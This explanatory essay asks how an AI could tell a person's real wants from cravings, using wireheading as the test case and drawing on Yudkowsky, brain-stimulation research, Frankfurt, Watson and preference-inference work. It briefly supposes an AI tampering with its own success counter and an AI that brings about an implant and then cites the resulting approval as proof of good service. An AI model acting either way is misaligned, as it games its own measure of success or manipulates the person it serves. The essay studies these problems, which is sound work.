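# How an AI could work out what a person really wants, with wireheading as the test case

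## What it means for an AI to respect a person's volition

An artificial intelligence (AI) that acts on someone's behalf needs some account of what that person wants. The simplest account, that people want whatever they ask for, works for most errands but fails when they ask for something because they have a fact wrong, are angry, or have a craving. It also offers no guidance on most of their lives, about which they give no instructions at all. These failures become more harmful as an AI becomes more capable. A search engine that takes a mistaken request literally wastes a minute, whereas a system with access to the person's savings or brain could do harm that no later request would undo.

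Wireheading is an extreme case of the problem. It means directly stimulating a person's reward system, the brain circuits behind pleasure and craving, so that pleasure or craving no longer depends on anything else in the person's life. Someone may ask for this and be glad to have it, yet have wished beforehand that somebody would keep them from it. An AI serving that person has to decide which of those wishes to act on.

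### Decision and volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to say what a very powerful AI ought to do for people, and he distinguished a person's *decision* from their *volition*. A decision is what a person actually asks for or chooses, with the knowledge and self-control they have at the time. Volition is what the person wants in the sense that matters to them, and a decision can differ from it because of ignorance, error or craving. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but there is a sense in which he wants box B, and that is his volition.

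Handing Fred box A clearly does not help him, but it is less clear what would. Yudkowsky lists several options: advise Fred to ask for box B, open both boxes and let him look, give him box B, burn box A with a flamethrower, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him choose badly so that he takes more care next time. Most of these bring Fred closer to the diamond, but they treat him differently. Opening the boxes leaves the choice with Fred, while burning box A takes it away from him. Moving the diamond gives him both what he asked for and what he wanted, but leaves him too confident in his own guesses. So an AI could know a person's volition exactly and still have to work out how it may act on it.

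Why is box A the wrong box? Yudkowsky offers four answers, which at first look interchangeable:

- Fred was disappointed on opening box A and would have been happier opening box B.
- One can predict that he will look back on box A with regret and on box B with satisfaction.
- He wanted "the box containing the diamond" and picked box A only because he took it for that box.
- If he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen box B.

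The answers about disappointment and regret depend on how Fred feels afterwards, while the other two depend on what he wanted when he chose. With diamonds this makes no difference, because all four answers favour box B. But suppose box A contains a gadget that makes its owner delighted with whatever he has just picked. Fred opens the box, finds no diamond, and is thrilled. He feels no disappointment or regret, but he wanted a diamond and did not get one. An AI that judged its helpfulness by Fred's later mood would count this as a success.

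Nobody can observe a person's volition directly, so an AI has to estimate it by some procedure that takes in facts about the person and the world, such as which box holds the diamond. Calling a procedure "volition-extrapolating" doesn't guarantee that it estimates what the person wants. Someone could give that name to a program that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves. Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have an AI act on what humankind would wish if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be.

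### Three boundaries

Even with one request from one person, an AI that looks past decisions to what the person wants must determine which of those wants count, where that person's affairs end and someone else's begin, and how much it may infer before it has to ask.

*Which wants count.* In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to murder a man named Steve, explaining that Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him. Suppose an observer could look inside Fred's mind and found that he simply hates Steve and that his talk of protecting others is rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. If his hatred were turned down, he would repudiate the plan and be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is no part of Fred's volition. The desire is discounted because of Fred's own view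 of desires like it, not because he has a simple fact wrong about the world around him, as in the diamond example. The AI therefore has to ask whether Fred wants this desire to influence what happens before it asks what would satisfy the desire.

That inference is powerful but risky, because it depends on the observer being right about Fred's real reasons. Yudkowsky grants that it is a longer inference than the one about the boxes. An AI that could dismiss any inconvenient request by calling the person's reasons a rationalisation would not be serving anyone.

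*Where one person's affairs end and another's begin.* Steve has a stake in the matter whatever Fred's volition turns out to be. Yudkowsky notes that he would not kill Steve in any case, since he need not help people in ways that conflict with his own ethics. He raises the case only to ask whether the killing would help Fred, considered in isolation. A person may want something wholeheartedly, after long thought and with all the facts, that an AI still ought not to do because of its effect on somebody else.

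*How far the AI may infer before it must ask.* An AI can sometimes infer what a person wants without being told. In one version of the story, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of a paperclip or a solar system, but it is safe to say that he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips. Other inferences are much less safe. Between friends, Yudkowsky sets a strict limit, which is to infer only what the friend would readily agree with. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should defer to him. Yudkowsky's reasons are that people are unreliable at predicting one another and have a strong evolved tendency to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". Parents and young children are a recognised exception.

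Yudkowsky does not apply the rule to machines unchanged. A genie might warn Fred that his wish is dangerous, be told to stop its insolent backtalk, and then grant the wish. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between killing Fred this way and shooting him. In 2004 he proposed that when a young AI's estimate of what people want becomes too unpredictable or self-contradictory, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. He wrote this for an AI acting for all of humanity, but an AI with one user would naturally call that user. This procedure applies only when the AI is in doubt, so it doesn't help when the AI is confident and the person, having listened, says no.

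### *Creating Friendly AI* and the Sysop

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) had already asked what a superintelligence, a mind far beyond any human one, should do with people's wishes. Most of the document concerns how to build an AI that could learn good goals and correct its makers' mistakes. For the goals themselves, it assumes a model called "volition-based Friendliness", in which the AI causes no involuntary pain, death or alteration, tries to do something about any it finds, and tries to fulfil people's requests. The document's FAQ summarizes this as an AI that does what you ask as long as it doesn't hurt anyone else.

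The word "involuntary" is important here because, in this scheme, pain and death are bad because people do not want them. Yudkowsky was willing to consider that death is wrong only to the extent that some individual does not want to die. Each individual then answers for themselves questions that philosophers have argued over for centuries, such as whether life is better than death.

Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with an extreme case, the Sysop, a superintelligence that acts as the operating system for all the matter in the solar system, something between a wish-granting genie and a law of physics. Killing, harming or altering someone without their explicit permission would be as impossible as breaking the conservation of momentum. Inhabitants could otherwise ask for whatever they liked, including superintelligence for themselves, so long as the request kept to a set of citizenship rules.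 The Sysop would refuse, for example, to give anyone more than their share of the solar system's resources, or to move somebody's mind into a computer and upgrade it against their will. It would also step in if a citizen created new minds in order to abuse them. A man who disliked supervision might never notice any until he tried to turn his own property into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house and got an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky conceded that this last scenario sounds like a child's fantasy, and he treated the Sysop as one possible outcome that an AI might or might not judge to be good.

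The citizenship rules define where one person's affairs end. They help much less with Fred and his boxes, since an AI that does what Fred asks gives him box A. The 2001 document does contain an early form of the later distinction. Yudkowsky imagines a planet where two factions fight over which side of the road to drive on, though both ultimately want fewer accidents. A perfect traffic controller would use whichever side is safer. He also discusses the old stories in which a djinn honours the letter of a wish, so that someone who asks for long life becomes a giant tortoise. In those stories the meaning of the wish is clear and the djinn ignores or misunderstands it. Fred's case is different because he really does mean box A, so an AI that understood his request perfectly could still hand him an empty box.

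Suppose an AI derives its goals from the principle that goals should satisfy people as much as possible. It could take the short cut of wireheading people, altering their brains until they are satisfied. Yudkowsky blocks this with a rule in the document that gives the AI's existing goals priority over the principles from which it derives new ones. Respect for consent is one of those existing goals, so the AI must reject a plan to change somebody's brain without consent. The rule does not stop the AI from wireheading a person who has agreed to it.

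It was also unclear what should count as consent. Yudkowsky quotes a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, whose citizens are minds running on computers. Nobody can intervene in a citizen's mind without consent, so a citizen who goes mad may suffer for tens of thousands of years, unable to authorise help. Yudkowsky inserts his own questions into the passage, asking how one defines consent, whether the citizen saw the madness coming, and whether they could have authorised help in advance. If people can accept help in advance, they can presumably refuse things in advance too, and an AI may then have to deal with contradictory instructions from the same person.

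Yudkowsky hoped for a future of endless growth in mind and character rather than "a sterile round of endless physical pleasures", but under volition-based Friendliness, somebody who asked for the sterile round would get it. The following year, Yudkowsky (2002) explained why he had accepted that kind of result in *Re: QUES: CFAI*, a reply to questions on a mailing list. He had once built his morality on life, truth and joy. He now thought that people may legitimately disagree about those, and that if someone says "I want to die", their opinion overrides his own view of the value of life. Freedom had therefore become the central good. But he was already leaning slightly towards an AI that respects freedom and also has some moral views of its own, provided he would be comfortable with strangers using the same method to build an AI whose morals might differ from his. Anyone who hopes that an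 AI will talk people out of wireheading should probably apply the same test and consider whether they would be comfortable with an AI that strongly favours it.

### Two meanings of wireheading

The word "wireheading" has two meanings, which can cause confusion. Yudkowsky traces the word to Larry Niven's science-fiction story "Death by Ecstasy", in which people wire electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains, and he mentions that Spider Robinson's novel *Mindkiller* also deals with the idea. Researchers have put electrodes into the reward systems of animals, and more rarely of people, since the 1950s. Writers on AI later borrowed the term for a machine that tampers with its own measure of success. Such an AI might keep a counter of the goals it has achieved, conclude that raising the counter is its real goal, and convert whole solar systems into storage for ever larger numbers.

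A machine that wireheads itself is malfunctioning. But an AI that works exactly as its designers intended and carries out every request could still turn a person into a wirehead. This human case tests whether an AI understands what a person wants.

Yudkowsky argued that a well-designed AI would avoid wireheading because it judges possible futures by its current goals. If it foresees a later version of itself flooded with pleasure because its goal system has broken down, it treats that as a fault to avoid, however content the later version would be. Human choices, by contrast, are on his account influenced partly by the *anticipation* of pleasure, since the pleasure itself arrives too late to affect a decision already made. A person who imagines life with an electrode may therefore be drawn to it and object to it at the same time.

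### Anna's implant

Suppose Anna has an AI that handles her money, appointments and much of her correspondence. A clinic offers her a safe brain implant that would give her intense pleasure permanently, without causing illness or shortening her life. Anna has never said what she thinks of such things. What should the AI do if she tells it to book the operation?

The ordinary checks all favour the operation. She has asked for it in plain words, and she can consent because she has read a full and accurate account of the procedure. The brain is her own, so the Sysop's citizenship rules would allow the operation (assuming that no child or other dependant relies on her), and the veto on altering people's brains lapses once she agrees. She will be satisfied afterwards, and if the AI asks her in a year's time whether it did the right thing, she will very likely say that it did.

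Her satisfaction is the least useful of these checks, because the implant would produce it in almost anyone, even a person who had dreaded the operation all her life. The gadget in box A raises the same problem. Telling Fred where the diamond was would have corrected his choice, but Anna may not be missing any facts. The implant will give her what she wants if she wants pleasure itself, but not if she wants the things that pleasure usually comes with, such as work that goes well or the company of people she loves. In that case, she will never feel their absence.

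Refusing is no safer as a general policy. Anna may want the implant and go on wanting it after any amount of reflection, and an AI that turned her down because its designers found the idea distasteful would be putting their volition in place of hers. The AI also can't settle the question by seeing how she feels afterward, since the operation changes the only person who could tell it. It surely should ask her beforehand, which takes little effort. But she would be answering with the offer in front of her, and a quick yes might come from something she values or only from the pull of the pleasure.

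## Why craving something is not the same as valuing it

A craving for a pleasure can take over a person's day and still have little to do with what the person cares about. Evidence comes from animals and patients with electrodes in their brains, and from later research on whether the brain produces craving and pleasure in the same way.

### Rats that worked for electric current

James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University, wanted to know whether an animal would ever seek out electrical stimulation of its brain. Researchers at Yale had already found an area where stimulation made animals avoid whatever triggered it, as Olds recalled in a passage quoted in HedWeb's *James Olds*. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *James Olds* (1999), he put a rat with an electrode in its brain into an open field and used a hand-held button to give it a quarter-second of current. The rat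 kept returning to the spot where it had received the last shock.

Olds and his colleague Peter Milner then let the animals control the current, an experiment they reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954). Each time a rat pressed a lever in its box, it received a brief pulse to the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that the rats got nothing else for pressing, yet they pressed continually, at a rate comparable to that for natural rewards. Olds and Milner inferred that the stimulation was rewarding in itself. A textbook caption, Macmillan's *Olds and Milner experiment*, gives a far higher rate of thousands of presses an hour, but for electrodes in the hypothalamus, so the figure may not apply to the septal rats. The effect also depended on where the electrode was placed. In one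 early survey of 76 sites, rats stimulated themselves repeatedly at 36 and avoided the current at 11.

Counting lever presses measures how hard a rat will work for the current. It doesn't reveal whether the rat enjoys it.

### The few human cases

People can at least describe what they feel. From the 1950s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath at Tulane University stimulated the septal area of the brain in patients with schizophrenia, which he thought was a disorder of emotion. Patients reported pleasure, but *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* reports that the treatment did not work well and that early complications such as infections and seizures were common. According to the New York Review of Books, Heath counted thirteen of nineteen patients as markedly or significantly improved. Other psychiatrists objected that he had no adequate control group. Two of the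 patients died of brain abscesses after electrodes were implanted.

Heath's group also let patients stimulate their own brains. In an experiment published in 1963, a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures had a lever and a button, and the researchers kept changing which electrode each one activated. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* treats this as a clear example of mind control.

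The most notorious case is B-19, a 24-year-old gay man who had repeatedly been in hospital for suicidal depression. In *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (1972), Moan and Heath reported that stimulation brought him pleasure, euphoria, relaxation, confidence and sexual motivation. They used these effects to try to make him heterosexual. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to "Cure" Homosexuality* reports that he pressed the stimulation button 1,200, 1,500 and 900 times on different occasions and protested when the researchers took the device away. He had agreed to the experiment, but he was in custody at the time.

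Baumeister (2000) found in *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* that nearly all accounts of the Tulane work praised it for almost twenty years. Sharp public criticism began only in the early 1970s. The Independent's *The man who fried gay people's brains* reports that Heath tested a "brainwashing" drug on a prisoner for the CIA and denied it for decades. This record also weakens the scientific evidence. Heath had a theory to defend, and patients who depended on him may have told him what he hoped to hear.

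A later case is more informative about craving. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Her doctors had intended it to relieve chronic pain, but it also produced erotic sensations. At worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and family commitments. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, often tampered with the device to get a stronger current, and carried on despite episodes of abnormal heart rhythm. In the last two years the report covers, along with her compulsive use, she had anxiety attacks and feelings of unreality and was almost completely inactive. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the report at length.

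At times she begged for limits on her access to the stimulator, and each time she soon demanded it back. An assistant that only followed instructions would have kept locking the device away and returning it. Her pleas at least suggest that she did not want the craving to control her life. Economists have studied milder versions of this conflict in field experiments on self-control.

Portenoy and colleagues concluded that the case showed deep brain stimulation could be addictive. One patient can show that this is possible, but not how often it happens. Mind Hacks mentions a similar report from 2005, about a man with Parkinson's disease who grew fond of the "morphine like" feeling he got by switching his stimulator on and off. Most of the other human evidence comes from Heath's patients. All of these people were ill, and none had anything like the safe, permanent pleasure the clinic offers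 Anna.

### Wanting without liking, and liking without wanting

B-19 and the woman with the thalamic electrode enjoyed the stimulation and felt driven to repeat it, but the pleasure may not have caused the drive, though that is a natural assumption. Scientists made the same assumption about dopamine, a chemical messenger in the reward system. The dominant theory in the 1980s was that dopamine produced the pleasure of food, drugs and sex. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) recall that they believed this too, until experiments on rats contradicted it.

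Kent Berridge and his colleagues needed a measure of pleasure that did not depend on how hard an animal would work, so they used facial expressions. Human infants lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and rats make similar faces. An experimenter can put sugar solution directly into a rat's mouth, so the rat does not have to want it enough to go and get it.

The researchers then used a nerve poison to remove 98–99% of the dopamine from the brain's reward areas. The rats stopped eating and drinking and pursued no other reward. Yet when sugar reached their mouths, they licked their lips as much as normal rats did. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, and a drug that did not act on dopamine could make sweet tastes more pleasant to them. So the rats could still feel pleasure after losing almost all their motivation.

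Increasing dopamine activity gave the complementary result. Rats pursued and ate more food, but their faces showed no extra pleasure.

Studies of people give similar results. According to Robinson and Berridge, lowering dopamine reduces how much people say they want rewards, including drugs, but not how much they say they like them. Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine, yet patients gave milkshakes normal ratings even when they felt apathetic about them. Pleasure appears to depend on different circuits. *On the physiology of jouissance* describes several "hot-spots" that respond to opioids, and notes that raising dopamine is not enough to give people pleasure. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* reports that Berridge and Robinson have described the systems for wanting as large and robust, and those for liking as smaller and more fragile.

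Robinson and Berridge put "wanting" in quotation marks when they mean a pull that cues such as the sight of a syringe can trigger, which they also call incentive salience. Ordinary wanting, such as wanting to finish a degree, involves an explicit goal. The pull can operate without the person noticing it. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They felt no effect from either, said both were worthless, and often insisted they had tried the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

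Researchers have made rats seek out something that only hurts them. They stimulated the amygdala, a brain region, whenever a rat encountered a rod that gave it mildly painful shocks. Normal rats avoid the rod after one or two encounters, but these rats kept returning to touch it. They even climbed over a barrier to reach it, although the stimulation did not make the shocks pleasant.

### Addiction as sensitised wanting

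In 1993 Robinson and Berridge based a theory of addiction on this separation between wanting and liking. In some people, repeated use of a drug makes the dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it. This change, which they called incentive sensitisation, lasts for months or years after the person stops taking the drug, and it increases wanting but not liking. It would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended, even when they expect little pleasure. In one ten-year study of heavy drinkers, those who became addicted wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high but did not grow.

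Sensitised wanting comes in bursts, which cues and stress can set off. The theory applies only to vulnerable people. Robinson and Berridge cite an estimate that 25–40% of those who try heroin become addicted.

Drugs for Parkinson's disease provide some of the best human evidence. Some of them stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and by one estimate up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, for instance to gamble, shop or binge-eat. Others crave their dopamine medication and take far more than prescribed, although they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do. *True vignettes* describes a woman on one of the dopamine drugs who became fascinated by vacuum cleaners. She bought several and went to look at more whenever she visited a department store, though she herself found the interest bizarre.

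Robinson and Berridge conclude that thirty years of evidence support the theory, but they are defending their own work, and other researchers dispute parts of it. George Koob and colleagues argue that addicts mainly take drugs to escape withdrawal and other distress, while researchers such as Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins emphasise habit. Robinson and Berridge reply that people relapse when they are not in distress, and that finding money and a dealer every day takes more ingenuity than a habit would. Some investigators also doubt that opioids such as heroin depend on dopamine in the way the theory requires. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* addressed this challenge in 2026. The evidence that wanting and liking are separate is stronger than the evidence that their separation explains most addiction.

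Craving something without valuing it may be unusual in everyday life. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that wanting normally follows how rewarding a thing is, and that the two diverge mostly when something interferes artificially with dopamine. The two can also disappear together. *Anhedonia After a Selective Bilateral Lesion of the Globus Pallidus* (2006) describes a man who became severely depressed and lost his craving for drugs after damage to one small brain structure. These points matter less for wireheading than for ordinary life, because a brain implant interferes artificially.

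An implant could therefore affect Anna in at least two ways. If it acted mainly on wanting, she might press a button all day and get little pleasure from it. If it acted only on liking, she might feel intense pleasure and still be able to leave the device alone for a week. Nobody has built either device for people, and Anna might come to crave the second one as she learned to associate things with the pleasure. But she could reasonably accept the second device and refuse the first, whether or not a life of pure pleasure is good. Before booking anything, her AI needs to find out which kind the clinic is selling and whether she knows the difference.

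The research also gives an AI reason not to treat a request as genuine just because the person made it deliberately. Robinson and Berridge argue that a compulsion can work by distorting a person's choices. They accept that addicts respond to incentives and often choose when to use, which leads some theorists to deny that addiction is ever compulsive. A person in this state can compare prices, make appointments and explain her plans clearly, so her decision would look ordinary to an AI.

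### Frankfurt's three addicts

If a deliberate request can still come from a craving, the AI needs some way to tell which desires a person endorses. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed one in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; reprinted in Gary Watson's 1982 collection *Free Will*). He starts by distinguishing people's first-order desires, for things such as a drug, from their second-order desires to have, or not to have, other desires.

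Wanting to have a desire does not always mean wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving, so as to understand it, but who has no wish to take the drug. What matters for Frankfurt is which desire a person wants to be moved by when they act. He calls this a second-order volition, and he illustrates it with three addicts whose physical cravings are equally strong:

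- The unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it. He wants the drug and also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. When he takes the drug, he can sensibly say that something other than himself moved him.
- The wanton addict has no view about which of his desires should win. He may reason carefully about how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants to be moved by his craving.
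- The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. If his craving began to fade, he would try to restore it.

The woman resembled the unwilling addict when she begged for limits on her stimulator, but she also repeatedly demanded it back, so there is some doubt about which wish she endorsed. Scanlon explains that the willing addict acts freely when he takes the drug but lacks free will, because he would take it whether or not he approved of the craving.

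This test is attractive for an AI because it relies on the person's own view of their desires. The designers don't have to decide that pleasure is unworthy, and the test permits an addiction that somebody really wants. But Frankfurt places almost no restriction on how people form second-order volitions, so they may form them on a whim, without serious thought about what is at stake.

### Watson's objection and Frankfurt's reply

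In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson objected that a second-order desire is just another desire. Suppose a smoker wants a cigarette and also wants not to be moved by that want. The second want adds another desire to the conflict but doesn't explain why it should have more authority than the craving. The smoker might not care which of his second-order desires wins, and appealing to third-order desires raises the same problem.

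Frankfurt had anticipated part of this. He argued that once someone commits decisively to a desire, no question remains about their higher-order desires. Watson thought this was arbitrary, since it amounts to refusing to consider desires of a still higher order.

Watson proposed that people instead distinguish between what they desire and what they value. In one of his examples, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. He sees no value in doing so, not even a slight value outweighed by other considerations. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that they would say, when calm and not deceiving themselves, make up a good and defensible life. People want to act on certain desires because of what they value. Appetites can still matter, because people may value eating or sex partly for the pleasure of satisfying an appetite.

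Frankfurt replied in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) with a comparison to arithmetic, which lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare outline. Someone adding up a column of figures could check the total forever, but at some point decides that no further checking is warranted, and stopping there is not arbitrary. In the same way, a person can settle which desire to endorse without consulting an endless series of higher desires. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, accepts that this stops the regress but denies that it provides a sufficient basis for being a person.

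Frankfurt also came to separate identifying with a desire from valuing its object. According to the same notes, he held that people can identify with a desire that they consider trivial or do not approve of. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) reports his view that the idea of a desire being one's own cannot explain what valuing is. This weakens Watson's objection to Frankfurt, but it also means that it matters more which test an AI uses. Someone may wholeheartedly want to spend the evening on a silly game that has no place in their idea of a good life, and an assistant that always deferred to their stated values would be tiresome. Watson later conceded, according to MIT OpenCourseWare, that people may freely do things they do not value most.

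### Anna before and after the implant

Before the operation, the AI could use Frankfurt's test by asking Anna whether she wants to be moved by her desire for the implant. If she says that she keeps rereading the clinic's advertisement late at night and wishes she could stop, she resembles the unwilling addict, and her request is poor evidence of her volition. If she has never thought about the matter, she is acting like the wanton with respect to this desire, and she has no settled view for the AI to discover. If she has thought about it and is glad to want the implant, she passes.

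Watson's test, unlike Frankfurt's, requires asking Anna what she considers a good life and whether the implant has a place in it. She might pass Frankfurt's test with a firm but hasty yes, then find she cannot defend the choice by any standard she holds. Or she might explain calmly that she has always thought pleasure the best thing in life. When the AI asks also matters, because Watson warns that a desire can influence someone's judgement while it lasts. Robinson and Berridge mention flight attendants who smoke but typically feel no craving on a long flight until it is nearly over. Similarly, Anna's answer on a quiet afternoon at home may be more reliable than one she gives in the clinic's waiting room.

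If the implant gives her a craving that she hates, both tests count against her demands for more current after the operation. If it gives her pleasure but leaves her other attitudes unchanged, the AI can ask her the same questions again and learn something from her answers.

The hardest case is an implant that also makes her endorse it. By Frankfurt's test she is now a willing addict, perhaps more wholehearted than she was about anything before the operation. Watson's test may do slightly better. If her approval lasts only while the current is on, a pause could reveal what she still values, provided she agreed to one. But if the implant has rewritten her standards of a good life, she will pass Watson's test, because she will defend the implant calmly and sincerely by those standards.

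Watson recognised this problem in his introduction to *Free Will*, where he asked whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions people to be content, might have effective second-order volitions. He thought that brainwashing needed a different treatment from compulsive desire, and admitted that the difficulty also applied to his own theory. Both tests examine how a person's attitudes fit together at a given time, not how the person came to have them. An AI that relied on either test could arrange the operation and then cite Anna's approval as proof that it had served her well. Frankfurt considered a person whom someone else had deliberately turned into a willing addict, and concluded that both may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug.

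## Working out what a person values from what they do and say

To apply either Frankfurt's or Watson's test, someone must ask Anna about her attitudes and get a considered answer. An AI that runs her errands will seldom have that conversation, so it must infer what she values from a record of her purchases, messages, late nights and broken resolutions. The standard method in economics, called revealed preference, is to assume that people choose what they want and infer their wants from their choices, but that assumption fails for anyone who keeps doing things they regret.

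### One relapse, two explanations

Suppose Tom gave up heroin three months ago. On Friday he passes the street where he used to buy it, and he relapses. We can't tell from this whether he values the drug and went to get it, or values staying clean and failed.

More observation can help, but it may not settle whether Tom values heroin. On Saturday, he flushes the rest of it down the toilet and rings a clinic, which seems to count against the view that he values the drug. But his behaviour is also consistent with valuing heroin on Fridays and a flat with no heroin in it on Saturdays, or with valuing the drug and being bad at keeping it.

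Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that any set of values can be made to fit a person's behaviour, given suitable assumptions about how the person acts on them. They describe a person as a *reward function* and a *planner*. The reward function, R, scores every action in every situation and represents what the person values. The planner, p, turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. A planner and reward function together fit the person's behaviour, π, when p(R) = π.

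The proof is that any set of values is compatible with π if the planner ignores those values and produces π regardless. So an AI could know what Tom would do in every possible situation and still have no idea what he values. Interviewing him doesn't solve this, because his answers are also behaviour, and they could come from a planner that makes him always misdescribe himself.

The AI also cannot rule out a bad outcome by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues about machines that receive corrupted rewards. Whatever the AI does, there is some reward function, consistent with the person's behaviour, by which it falls short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

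### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

An explanation in which the planner ignores the person's values is silly, and scientists normally rule out silly explanations by preferring simpler ones. So Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether simplicity would pick out the right explanation. They measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.

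Any explanation that fits must produce Tom's behaviour when somebody runs it, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Three silly explanations come very close to that minimum:

- Tom values nothing, and simply behaves as he does.
- Tom values doing exactly what he does at each moment, and always succeeds.
- Tom values the opposite of what he does, and gets it wrong every time.

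A sensible explanation needs many more details, including how strongly Tom is drawn to a familiar street and how much more strongly when he is tired. Armstrong and Mindermann use the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. A full account would have to include this bias and also explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a sensible explanation from its reverse. If we reverse all of Tom's values and also reverse his planner, the predicted behaviour stays the same. The reversed explanation implies that Tom loves everything he avoids, but its program is only a few symbols longer.

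Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any values can fit any behaviour, and they call the proof trivial. Their results on simplicity assume a "reasonable" programming language, because somebody could design a language in which the true explanation is one character long. Nobody has an agreed definition of a reasonable language. They conjecture that sensible explanations are longer than silly ones, partly because people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple theory of it.

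### Assumptions that break the tie

Tom's sister and friends would probably have no doubt that he wants to stay clean. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from such agreement that people share assumptions about what others are likely to value and how they tend to go wrong. They call these *normative assumptions*, because nobody can derive them from observation alone. The assumption that people act against their values more often when a strong cue is near would settle Tom's case, because the phone call on Saturday would then count for more than the purchase on Friday. The research on wanting and liking makes this assumption plausible, but treating a response to a cue as an error is still a value judgement.

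Armstrong and Mindermann object to assuming that people describe their own values correctly, because these descriptions change for trivial reasons, such as the order of the questions. In one experiment, some participants reversed their view of which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. An AI that deferred to people's own descriptions would still have to choose among conflicting ones.

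An AI might instead look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and decides to call his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by losing, having guessed from his confidence that his hand is better. These aims are opposites, but both lead her to call. Someone who could see whether Alice was calculating odds or studying Bob's face could tell which aim she had. That would be easy if Alice were a program with clearly named variables, but nobody can yet read a brain that way.

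### Lunch, doughnuts and impatience

In practice, researchers choose a few specific human failings and build them into the inference. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) chose false beliefs and impatience in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They had in mind people like the daily smoker who wishes to quit and regrets every cigarette. A program that treats his smoking as his preference plus random noise may predict his behavior well and still get his values wrong.

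Hyperbolic discounting represents impatience by dividing the value of a future reward by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* measures how impatient the person is. With *k* = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. But $100 after 30 days is worth about $3.23 today (100/31), and $110 after 31 days is worth about $3.44 (110/32). The person therefore plans to wait for the $110, but takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

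Evans and colleagues call an agent sophisticated if it foresees this change of mind and naive if it doesn't. In their examples, agents walk across a small grid to find lunch. Alice sets off towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and goes in. Another branch was closer to where she started.

Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 to Alice and a meal at the café is worth V. The near branch is two steps from her starting point, the far branch three, and the café five, with *k* = 1 and delays in steps. At the start, the near branch is worth 6/3 = 2 to her and the café V/6. She headed for the café, so V is more than 12. At the door of the far branch, the doughnut is worth its full 6, while the café, two steps further on, is worth V/3. She went in, so V is less than 18. Although Alice ate the doughnut, she values the café meal between two and three times as much.

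The real program uses Bayes' rule to weigh many explanations at once. Alice might have acted at random, or she might have wanted a doughnut and not known about the near branch. Beth, a sophisticated agent, takes a longer route to the café that doesn't pass the doughnuts. She may be avoiding temptation, but if a noodle shop on that route has closed, she may only have gone that way hoping for noodles.

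In one case, an agent eats at the doughnut shop on two days and takes Beth's long route to the café on a third. The program assigned a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A version that didn't account for impatience concluded that the agent preferred doughnuts, and had to treat the long walk as noise.

Evans and colleagues showed the same three lunches to 50 people, and 54% also thought the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so that result is compatible with an even split. Another experiment gives better support. They told 120 people that the agent knew the area and showed them two earlier visits to the café, and these people rated temptation as the best explanation of both Alice's route and Beth's. Without that history, people more often suggested a false belief or a plain preference.

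Agreement with human judges shows that the program's assumptions match people's ordinary ones, which may be wrong. Evans and colleagues also decided in advance that an agent's real preference is the one it would have if it didn't discount for delay. That is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though a reasonable one for choices about lunch.

### When more use means less benefit

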